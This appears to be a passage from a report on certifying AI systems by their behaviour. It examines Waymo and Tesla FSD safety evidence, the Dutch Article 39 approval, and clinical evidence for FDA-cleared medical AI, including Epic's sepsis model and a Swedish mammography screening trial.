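Waymo published its own, much larger analysis in September 2026. Over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The 82 per cent reduction implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, so the improvement did not come from protecting passengers by putting other people at greater risk. Loupia also cautions that the results depend on the method of comparison. Waymo chose where its cars drove and made the comparison itself, but the difference is too large to be due to chance, and the independent study found a difference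 in the same direction.

Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but they are too few to compare its fatality rate precisely with that of human drivers, who would have had only about three fatalities over that distance at the national rate. RAND's figure also assumes no fatalities, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 when a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other stationary vehicles. A single fatality raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The miles also came from several versions of the software.

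This evidence is far better than anything Waymo could have offered before launch. Its main limitation for certification is that it came from running the service, so an authority that required it in advance would never have allowed the service to start. Other companies cannot rely on it either, because it is weak evidence about a car with different sensors and software.

The averages also hide differences between places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the independent study's good overall result. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. The rate is the right measure of whether the cars are becoming safer, but residents are affected by the total number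 of crashes.

A single dangerous situation can be even harder to detect. Suppose Waymo's cars met a closed work zone once in every million miles, always drove into it, and injured someone one time in 20. Over 271 million miles, this would add about 14 injury crashes, and the reported reduction in such crashes would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have affected its injury statistics. California acted on the cars' behaviour without waiting for a crash rate to rise.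 It also limited the ban to freeways, where the incidents had occurred, and a week later the cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

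## The Dutch approval of Tesla's learned driving system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets while the driver watches the road. According to *Article 39*, Tesla's published summary of its evidence, the system uses eight cameras and a neural network that learned to drive by imitating people. Such a network has few distinct parts that an authority could test separately, so the approval shows how far an authority can certify a whole car from its behaviour.

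RDW stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving, and the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take over at once. Cabin sensors monitor them, and the system warns them if they look away. If they ignore the warnings, it slows the car to a stop. Drivers who are repeatedly inattentive temporarily lose access to FSD.

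### Why FSD needed an exemption

UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for systems that assist a driver who remains in charge. Tesla argued that FSD could not comply, because the regulation expects deterministic, rule-based behaviour and restricts what a system may do and where. It requested five exemptions, which would allow FSD to:

1. start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on motorways, without asking drivers to hold the wheel, as long as it can watch them;
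2. do the same on other roads;
3. start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is distracted;
4. corner harder than the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration;
5. exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to keep up with traffic.

All five concern the car's behaviour, which conventional software could also produce. Ordinary code can also stop a neural network from speeding. The conflict with the regulation is therefore partly about the behaviour Tesla wanted, regardless of the technology. But the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), says some individual exemptions were needed because of the system's design, since the rules assume separate functions running in parallel, while FSD works as a single unit.

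The third request sounds the most alarming because it removes a check on the driver just as the car changes lanes. A possible defence is that waiting to change lanes can also be dangerous, for instance if the car's lane is about to end.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows approval of new technology that existing rules do not fit. The maker must show a national authority that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, and other member states may recognise that approval. For approval across the EU, a committee of member states must vote in favour. If the EU authorises FSD, the Commission must adapt the rules so that every manufacturer can use the same technology. Traficom expects this change to take about two years. Ford's hands-off system for motorways also has an Article 39 approval.

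Tesla therefore had to show that FSD with a driver is as safe as other assisted driving, not that FSD alone drives as well as a careful human. UN Regulation 185 will require that level of driving from cars that perform the whole driving task.

### Collisions in North America

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports an assessment lasting more than 18 months. RDW staff spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs. They also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. At an average of 50 km/h, 3,000 hours of driving would cover only 150,000 km, so Tesla's own test cars probably drove most of the 1.8 million km. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that Tesla carried out 4,500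 track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations, and that FSD had to meet more than 400 requirements.

Track tests can reveal repeatable faults and show whether the driver warnings work, but they cannot measure how often rare crashes happen. If FSD had passed all 1,000 of RDW's runs, the result would rule out only failure rates above about one in 330 runs.

Tesla's main evidence on crashes comes from its customers in North America, who drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD from January to October 2025. RDW spent several months auditing the data with the company. The table compares FSD with recent Teslas that people drove themselves and that had features such as automatic emergency braking. A collision is "major" if an airbag or similar restraint fires. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any time in the preceding five seconds, even if the driver took over before the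 crash.

| Type of road | FSD, North America (major collisions per million miles) | Driven by hand, North America | Driven by hand, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Busier town streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

Within North America, the rate with FSD is 40 to 69 per cent lower. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but FSD may not be the cause. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as associations, not estimates of FSD's effect.

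Drivers choose when to switch the system on, which can make it look safer than it is. Suppose FSD and human drivers both have 0.2 major collisions per million miles in good weather and 1.2 in bad weather. If 20 per cent of the miles driven by hand are in bad weather, but only 5 per cent of the FSD miles, the overall rates are 0.40 for human drivers and 0.25 for FSD. FSD would appear 38 per cent safer, even though the two are equally safe in the same weather. If nobody used FSD in bad weather, the apparent benefit would be 50 per cent, so weather alone may not explain the 69 per cent gap on main roads, though several factors together could.

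FSD compares less favourably with European drivers. On motorways and local streets, American FSD did about as well as Europeans driving their own Teslas. This may understate its performance in Europe, where recent Teslas driven by hand have about 40 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than in North America. But RDW warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. The collision data also end in October 2025, before Tesla released version 2026.3.6, which RDW approved.

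### What the European miles can show

Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, and Tesla attributes no collisions to the system. By the 3/*p* rule for failure-free trials, this record rules out only rates above about 3.8 collisions per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. European drivers of recent Teslas have between 0.1 and 0.6 major collisions per million miles, depending on the road, so FSD could collide many times as often as they do and still produce this record.

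By Tesla's own figures, those drivers would have had an average of about 0.2 major and 0.6 minor collisions over the same distance on a similar mix of roads. They would have had an 82 per cent chance of no major collision and a 44 per cent chance of no collision at all. To show that FSD has major collisions no more often than they do, the test cars would have had to drive about 12 million miles without one.

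The actual result is weaker still, because Tesla excludes collisions it does not attribute to FSD, while the rates for ordinary drivers include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Trained drivers also supervised the test cars, so the record reflects their skill as well as the network's performance.

The near-miss data are more informative because the events are more common, although the numbers are still small. On most roads, automatic emergency braking activated far less often in the European test cars than in customers' cars. On local streets, it activated 37 times in about 54,000 miles, slightly more often than for ordinary drivers. Tesla points out that this estimate is imprecise and mixes several software versions.

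Tesla also reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test is one encounter with a chosen road feature, such as a traffic light or a crossing. FSD passed over 99 per cent of them, including 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests, and none led to a safety-critical event. If the tests were independent, this would rule out rates above about one such event in 77,000 encounters, or about 15,000 miles of driving in a city with five of these features per mile. But the tests were not fully independent, because cars on a fixed route meet the same roundabout repeatedly. They are stronger evidence that FSD can handle European junctions than that it rarely crashes at them.

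The evidence grew quickly after the approval. In a statement following a parliamentary discussion on 16 June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the same rule, the upper limit is one incident per 8 million km, or 5 million miles. This is about 19 times lower than the limit from the engineering fleet, and it is based on driving by ordinary customers. It is still far too loose to be used to assess the risk of deaths, which are much rarer.

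The statement does not define "relevant", and the strength of the evidence about collisions depends on its meaning. Over 24 million km, European drivers of recent Teslas would have about four major collisions and a dozen minor ones. If RDW means that there were no major collisions of any kind, the result is good evidence that customers crash less with FSD, at least in the conditions where they choose to use it. If RDW means that FSD caused none, the comparison with ordinary drivers fails for the same reason as before. The cars also covered this distance in spring and early summer, so the result provides little evidence about driving on ice and snow.

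### The driver as part of the certified system

Tesla writes that judging FSD only by how it carries out manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". It lists driver monitoring, driver education, warnings and limits on the system as further "pillars" of safety. Traficom calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's "primary means of risk management".

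RDW therefore certified a car with an attentive, monitored driver, and the approval does not show that the network can drive safely without one. The driver is the safeguard around the learned component, but a driver can get bored, unlike the light beam that protects a robot cell. The program that judges where the driver is looking is also a neural network, so the check on the safeguard relies on a learned component too.

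The driver's attention can matter as much as the quality of the network. If FSD made a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 99 errors out of 100, the car would crash once in a million miles. If months of smooth driving made drivers less alert, so that they corrected only 95 out of 100, it would crash once in 200,000 miles, although the software was unchanged. With a new network that made a tenth as many errors, the car would still crash once in a million miles if drivers came to trust it so much that they corrected only 90 out of 100.

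The best evidence would therefore show how ordinary drivers behave after months of use. Tesla offers data on 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America over two months in late 2025. The system had warned the driver in the preceding seven seconds in only 2.5 per cent of them, and Tesla concludes that drivers are highly attentive. But that is still about 13 million lane changes, and the figure counts only warnings, so it misses any lapse the system did not detect. The data also come from the North American monitoring system.

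In a European study, Tesla found that drivers using FSD were at least as likely as manual drivers to check a mirror, window or screen before changing lanes. For lane changes to the right, 92 per cent did so with FSD and 81 per cent without it. The drivers were trained and used engineering cars, although Tesla told regulators that ride-alongs with untrained drivers gave consistent results. Neither set of results measures how drivers behave after months of commuting with FSD.

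There are signs that monitoring can fail. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the American road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. Films of sleeping drivers show that the safeguard can be missing when the car relies on it, but they cannot show how common the problem is. The European version may be stricter.

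An attentive driver may also react too slowly. Traficom points out that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grip it, when it may already be turning, while still watching the traffic. At 100 km/h, the car travels another 14 metres with each extra half-second. The agency also notes that FSD sometimes reacts faster than a person can, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes.

In April, RDW justified the approval by saying that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". After the June discussion in parliament, it described FSD as "at least as safe" as those systems. The later wording matches the legal test, and the published evidence supports it better.

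### Objections and RDW's replies

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group based in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for public evidence that FSD reduces crashes by more than the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that EU law already requires, and cited American research that found little evidence of such a benefit from partial automation. It also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use, because US investigators had concluded that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

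*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review in which researchers said Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch regulators misleading safety figures. RDW replied that it does not base its assessments solely on a manufacturer's information. Its data experts had checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and had reviewed the statistical analysis. RDW also made its own comparison between European test cars with FSD and recent Teslas without it.

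This answers the charge that RDW simply trusted Tesla, but the crash evidence remains a problem. The European test data are too few to show a low crash rate, so the strongest collision evidence comes from the American version of FSD. That version's good record is strong evidence for the European version only if the two are similar, in which case the problems that American regulators are investigating are relevant too. According to ETSC (2026), these problems include cars running red lights and failing to warn the driver when their cameras are degraded. In June, US accident investigators also began examining a crash in Texas in which a Tesla, reportedly driving itself, hit a house and killed a woman.

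Outsiders cannot settle the matter because most of the file is confidential. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval, so it cannot always discuss the substance. Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. Secrecy is easy to justify for software and designs, but harder for the pass criteria, a summary of the test results or the meaning of "relevant incidents", especially as Tesla has published its own collision counts.

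In June, ETSC wrote to transport ministers in most EU countries and asked who would investigate a serious crash, since Europe has no counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board. A fault in FSD could affect every car with the same software. ETSC reports that at a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for other countries that adopt the approval. RDW replied that it would discuss any situation that arose in such a country with the authorities there. This does not settle who would investigate a crash. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can impose measures on the company if the data reveal a problem.

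Some authorities that raised concerns were positive overall. Traficom did not dispute the safety benefits and found that FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver. It had doubts about particular situations, such as overtaking on winding roads with poor visibility. It also questioned a setting that let drivers raise the car's speed up to 50 per cent above the detected limit. Tesla defended the setting by saying that the car may misread a limit, and that keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. The Danish road authority recognised the approval in June, although the country's motoring association reported a serious error during its own assessment of FSD.

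### The vote that has not happened

By early December 2026, the member states had still not voted on approval, which needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that two earlier meetings ended without a vote and that the next one moved from 1 to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible then. About a dozen countries have individually recognised the Dutch approval. Italy is the most populous of them, and Germany has not joined.

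Tesla has changed the product to meet some of the objections. In Europe, it renamed the system from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving". Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that drivers can now set the speed no more than 10 per cent above the limit, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. Above 130 km/h they must hold the wheel, and the system warns inattentive drivers earlier. A conventional program can enforce these limits whatever the network does, but the limits do not help with an error at a legal speed, such as a missed red light.

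On 10 November the Dutch authorities submitted a revised list of changes. Matta reported in *Tesla FSD* on 4 December that the European Commission was still demanding further changes because of safety concerns, while Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped for approval within the month.

Accounts differ on what happens if the proposal fails. In November 2025, RDW wrote that without a majority the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands, and other countries could decide whether to adopt it. Jakobi reports that the national approvals would lapse after six months, which is what Article 39 provides if the Commission formally refuses an application.

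## Whether approved medical AI works in the clinic

Healthcare is a good place to find out whether evidence about part of a system carries over to the whole. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, mostly on evidence about the device alone. Researchers can also test a device together with the people using it, by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it and comparing the results. RDW could not test a car and its driver this directly, because it had too few European miles to measure how often they crash.

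### What the FDA approves

The FDA authorises a device for a stated purpose, such as flagging head scans that may show a brain haemorrhage. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) describes the agency's rules as built for static devices with specific uses. Nearly all AI devices are authorised through the 510(k) route, which relies on equivalence to a device already on sale. The maker of a program that flags haemorrhages might collect several hundred stored scans, ask specialists to agree on whether each shows a haemorrhage, and run the program on them. The maker would then report the sensitivity (the share of haemorrhages flagged) and the specificity (the share of other scans correctly cleared).

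Testing a program on stored cases is cheap and exact. A maker can include rare conditions and scans from many hospitals, and can test two programs on the same cases. For a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber and displays the outline for a doctor to check, such tests may be all the evidence a regulator needs.

A collection of stored cases usually has a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic does. If half the scans show a haemorrhage, a program with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity is right nine times out of ten when it flags a scan. If only one scan in 100 shows a haemorrhage, the same program is right about one time in twelve, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. With so many false alarms, staff may stop hurrying to read the scans it flags.

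Comparing a new device with an earlier one can also carry over gaps in evidence, since the earlier device may have had little clinical testing. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, add that the earlier device may even be one that its manufacturer voluntarily recalled.

### Few trials, and some recalls

Windecker and colleagues examined the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Only 41 of these studies were described as prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the cases, and 12 more as randomised. Another 193 used existing records, and the documents did not give the design of the other 259. Prospective or randomised studies were therefore reported for 6 per cent of the devices.

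In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found even less evidence. They linked 34 devices to registered trials and classed four of the trials as retrospective. Three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. But the researchers identified trials through registry numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance. Their title is therefore too strong, although a doctor relying on the same public summaries would find no more than they did. The FDA's list has since grown to 1,614 devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

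Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices had 182 recall events between them, most for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

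*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. That link may not be causal, because makers had also recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of pure software. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year if it had no study and 3.7 per cent if it had one, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. Recalls are also a poor measure of benefit, because a manufacturer has little reason to recall a program that works as described but provides no benefit.

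### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Each hour's delay in treatment raises mortality by about 4 per cent, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, built a model that reads a patient's record every 15 minutes and scores the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

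Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a study published in 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts during 6,971 stays, and only 12 per cent of those stays involved sepsis.

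Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model identified. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up. This figure is a much better measure of the model's possible contribution to care than the AUROC.

The two groups had measured different things. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by recognising patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

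Epic objected that the study left out the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model (MedCity News, 2021). But Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The best site reached 0.72, which is below Epic's range. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

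Epic's sepsis model did not have to undergo FDA review, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, so this was not a failure of FDA approval. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the case among the consequences of weak clearance standards, but it is evidence of the risk of relying on a developer's own accuracy figures. An FDA reviewer might or might not have questioned how Epic dated the onset of sepsis.

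A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. The National Law Review reports that the new guidance drops most of the wording that automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, but keeps it in at least one place. CITI Program, a training provider, still lists sepsis alerts among the functions the FDA regulates. In May 2026 the agency cleared a sepsis warning system based on research at Johns Hopkins University. According to epocrates, hospitals that use the system can seek extra payment from Medicare. This gives other developers a reason to apply for clearance.

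### A better model, with local differences

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. They set each site's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it scored.

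| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but a threshold suitable for Emory would have missed many more patients at Michigan. The last row also matters because the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, when the model is unreliable. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases, although some of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

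By August 2025, 95 organisations running 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Hospitals can tune the second version, so dozens of different models may be in use under one name. A regulator could approve the tuning method, but a test at Emory would not establish how well Michigan's model works.

Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the alerts saved lives, which also depends on how staff respond. In a trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth in Cleveland randomised 598 emergency patients whom Epic's early-warning system had flagged. For half of them, the system displayed the warning to staff and notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital in the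 following four weeks. One small trial in one department cannot establish whether the alerts save lives, but it shows that the developer's accuracy figures can fail to predict good clinical results as well as poor ones.

### A trial of the whole workflow

The largest randomised trial of AI in medical imaging was in breast screening in southern Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

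| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening detected more cancers in the AI group with no more false alarms, and in the interim results radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. Chance would not easily explain the difference in sensitivity.

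The 12 per cent reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings is less certain. These interval cancers tend to grow fast, so having fewer of them suggests that screening is catching dangerous tumours earlier. The two groups differed by 11 interval cancers, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups of this size, even if AI had no effect. The results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. A trial would need over a million women to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 per cent. This trial was designed to show only that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it did show that.

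Higher sensitivity does not prove that the women benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at or between screenings, so it also rises when radiologists find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the women with these extra cancers will have gained from earlier treatment, while others may have been treated unnecessarily. Only much longer follow-up could show an effect on deaths.

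The trial tested a workflow made up of the program, the rule for assigning radiologists and the radiologists themselves, so its result does not show how much each contributed. A radiologist reading alone might examine an image less carefully after seeing a low score, or spend the time saved on difficult cases. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so adding the program there would be a different change, measured against a different baseline. A hospital that bought the program but ignored the assignment rule could not rely on the Swedish result either.

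### When doctors and programs disagree

A doctor working with a more accurate program will not necessarily do better than the program alone. Suppose the program is right in 90 per cent of cases and the doctor in 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Exactly one of them will be right in 26 per cent of cases, the program in 18 per cent and the doctor in 8 per cent. To do better than the program alone, the doctor has to choose the right answer in more than 69 per cent of those cases. A doctor who chooses between the two answers at random will be right in 85 per cent of cases overall.

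In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those using ordinary references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the same group's 2025 study, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and further care, and access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of the model alone. Written cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

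Doctors may also follow wrong advice, even after training in the use of AI. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of such training. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

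In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the same tendency in mammography. They showed 27 radiologists assessments that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Highly experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Real screening programs make errors less often, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients. But if regulators approve a program on the assumption that experts will catch its mistakes, they need evidence for that assumption.

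The program can also change its users over time. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that adopts such a program becomes less able to manage without it, and tests on stored images would not reveal this.

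Reports from devices in use also describe problems with how people use them. Among the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, these were the most common kind of problem reported, affecting 12 devices. Software faults affected 11.

### Trials, local tests and monitoring

Whole-workflow trials measure what matters to patients, but they take a long time. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, nearly five years before the full results appeared. A trial of that size for every device on the FDA's list would need about 170 million participants. A trial's results also apply most directly to the version tested. A maker with a predetermined change control plan can release a new version after testing it on stored cases. But if the new version gives many more mammograms a score of 10, it will also change how many radiologists read each of them.

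It would make sense to reserve trials for programs that change who examines a patient or who gets treated, and to use cheaper tests for the rest. A trial of one version can also support later versions if the maker shows that they score the same images similarly and that the clinic uses them in the same way. That leaves much less doubt than there would be about a program never tried on patients.

Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients, as do Wong and colleagues. In a survey published in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the US hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data. The safest way to test a model is to run it for a few months and record its scores without showing them to staff. This shows whether the model suits the hospital's patients and records, but not how staff will respond to it.

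Small hospitals will struggle to measure a model's performance precisely. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year, 3 per cent of them involving sepsis, has 150 cases from which to estimate a sepsis model's sensitivity. If the model catches 60 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

Once staff can see the alerts, measuring accuracy becomes harder. Wong and colleagues count a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both for a patient who has no infection, and the alert may then be counted as correct. An alert may also be counted as false if it leads to treatment early enough to prevent sepsis. In their study, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which suggests that alerts added few false cases.

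In the United States, it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong, according to Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. They describe guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and companies. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, regards the lack of proof that tools work as a bigger obstacle than policy, as Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. (A sandbox is a scheme for trying out products under supervision.)

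Pooling data would help with the small numbers. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* describes a proposed national data network for finding benefits and harms across many hospitals, much like an existing FDA network for medical products. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Useful programs could then reach patients sooner, and makers would have a strong reason to finish their studies. The FDA has not settled how to measure AI devices in use. It asked for public comments in 2025, and hospitals replied in the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

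### Models that hospitals build themselves

Many programs never go through FDA review. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), models that hospitals develop themselves often fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, MedCity News found several hospitals using algorithms to predict the disease or its course, none of which the FDA had cleared.

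Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

There is a good case for treating models that hospitals build themselves differently from commercial ones. A hospital that builds a sepsis model can test it on the patients it will serve, watch how its own nurses respond, and correct it within days. It has less need to show that the model works elsewhere. A full commercial review of each model could cost more than the hospital would save, and might lead it to buy a product that nobody had tested on its patients.

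But the hospital would be developer, user and judge at once, and its staff might be reluctant to report that a colleague's model had harmed patients. Academic centres also have statisticians and engineers that most hospitals lack, so the approach would not suit a small rural hospital. If such a hospital wanted to borrow a university's model, it would need new local evidence that the model worked, even if the university had tested it thoroughly.

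## Certifying from behaviour without explaining the model

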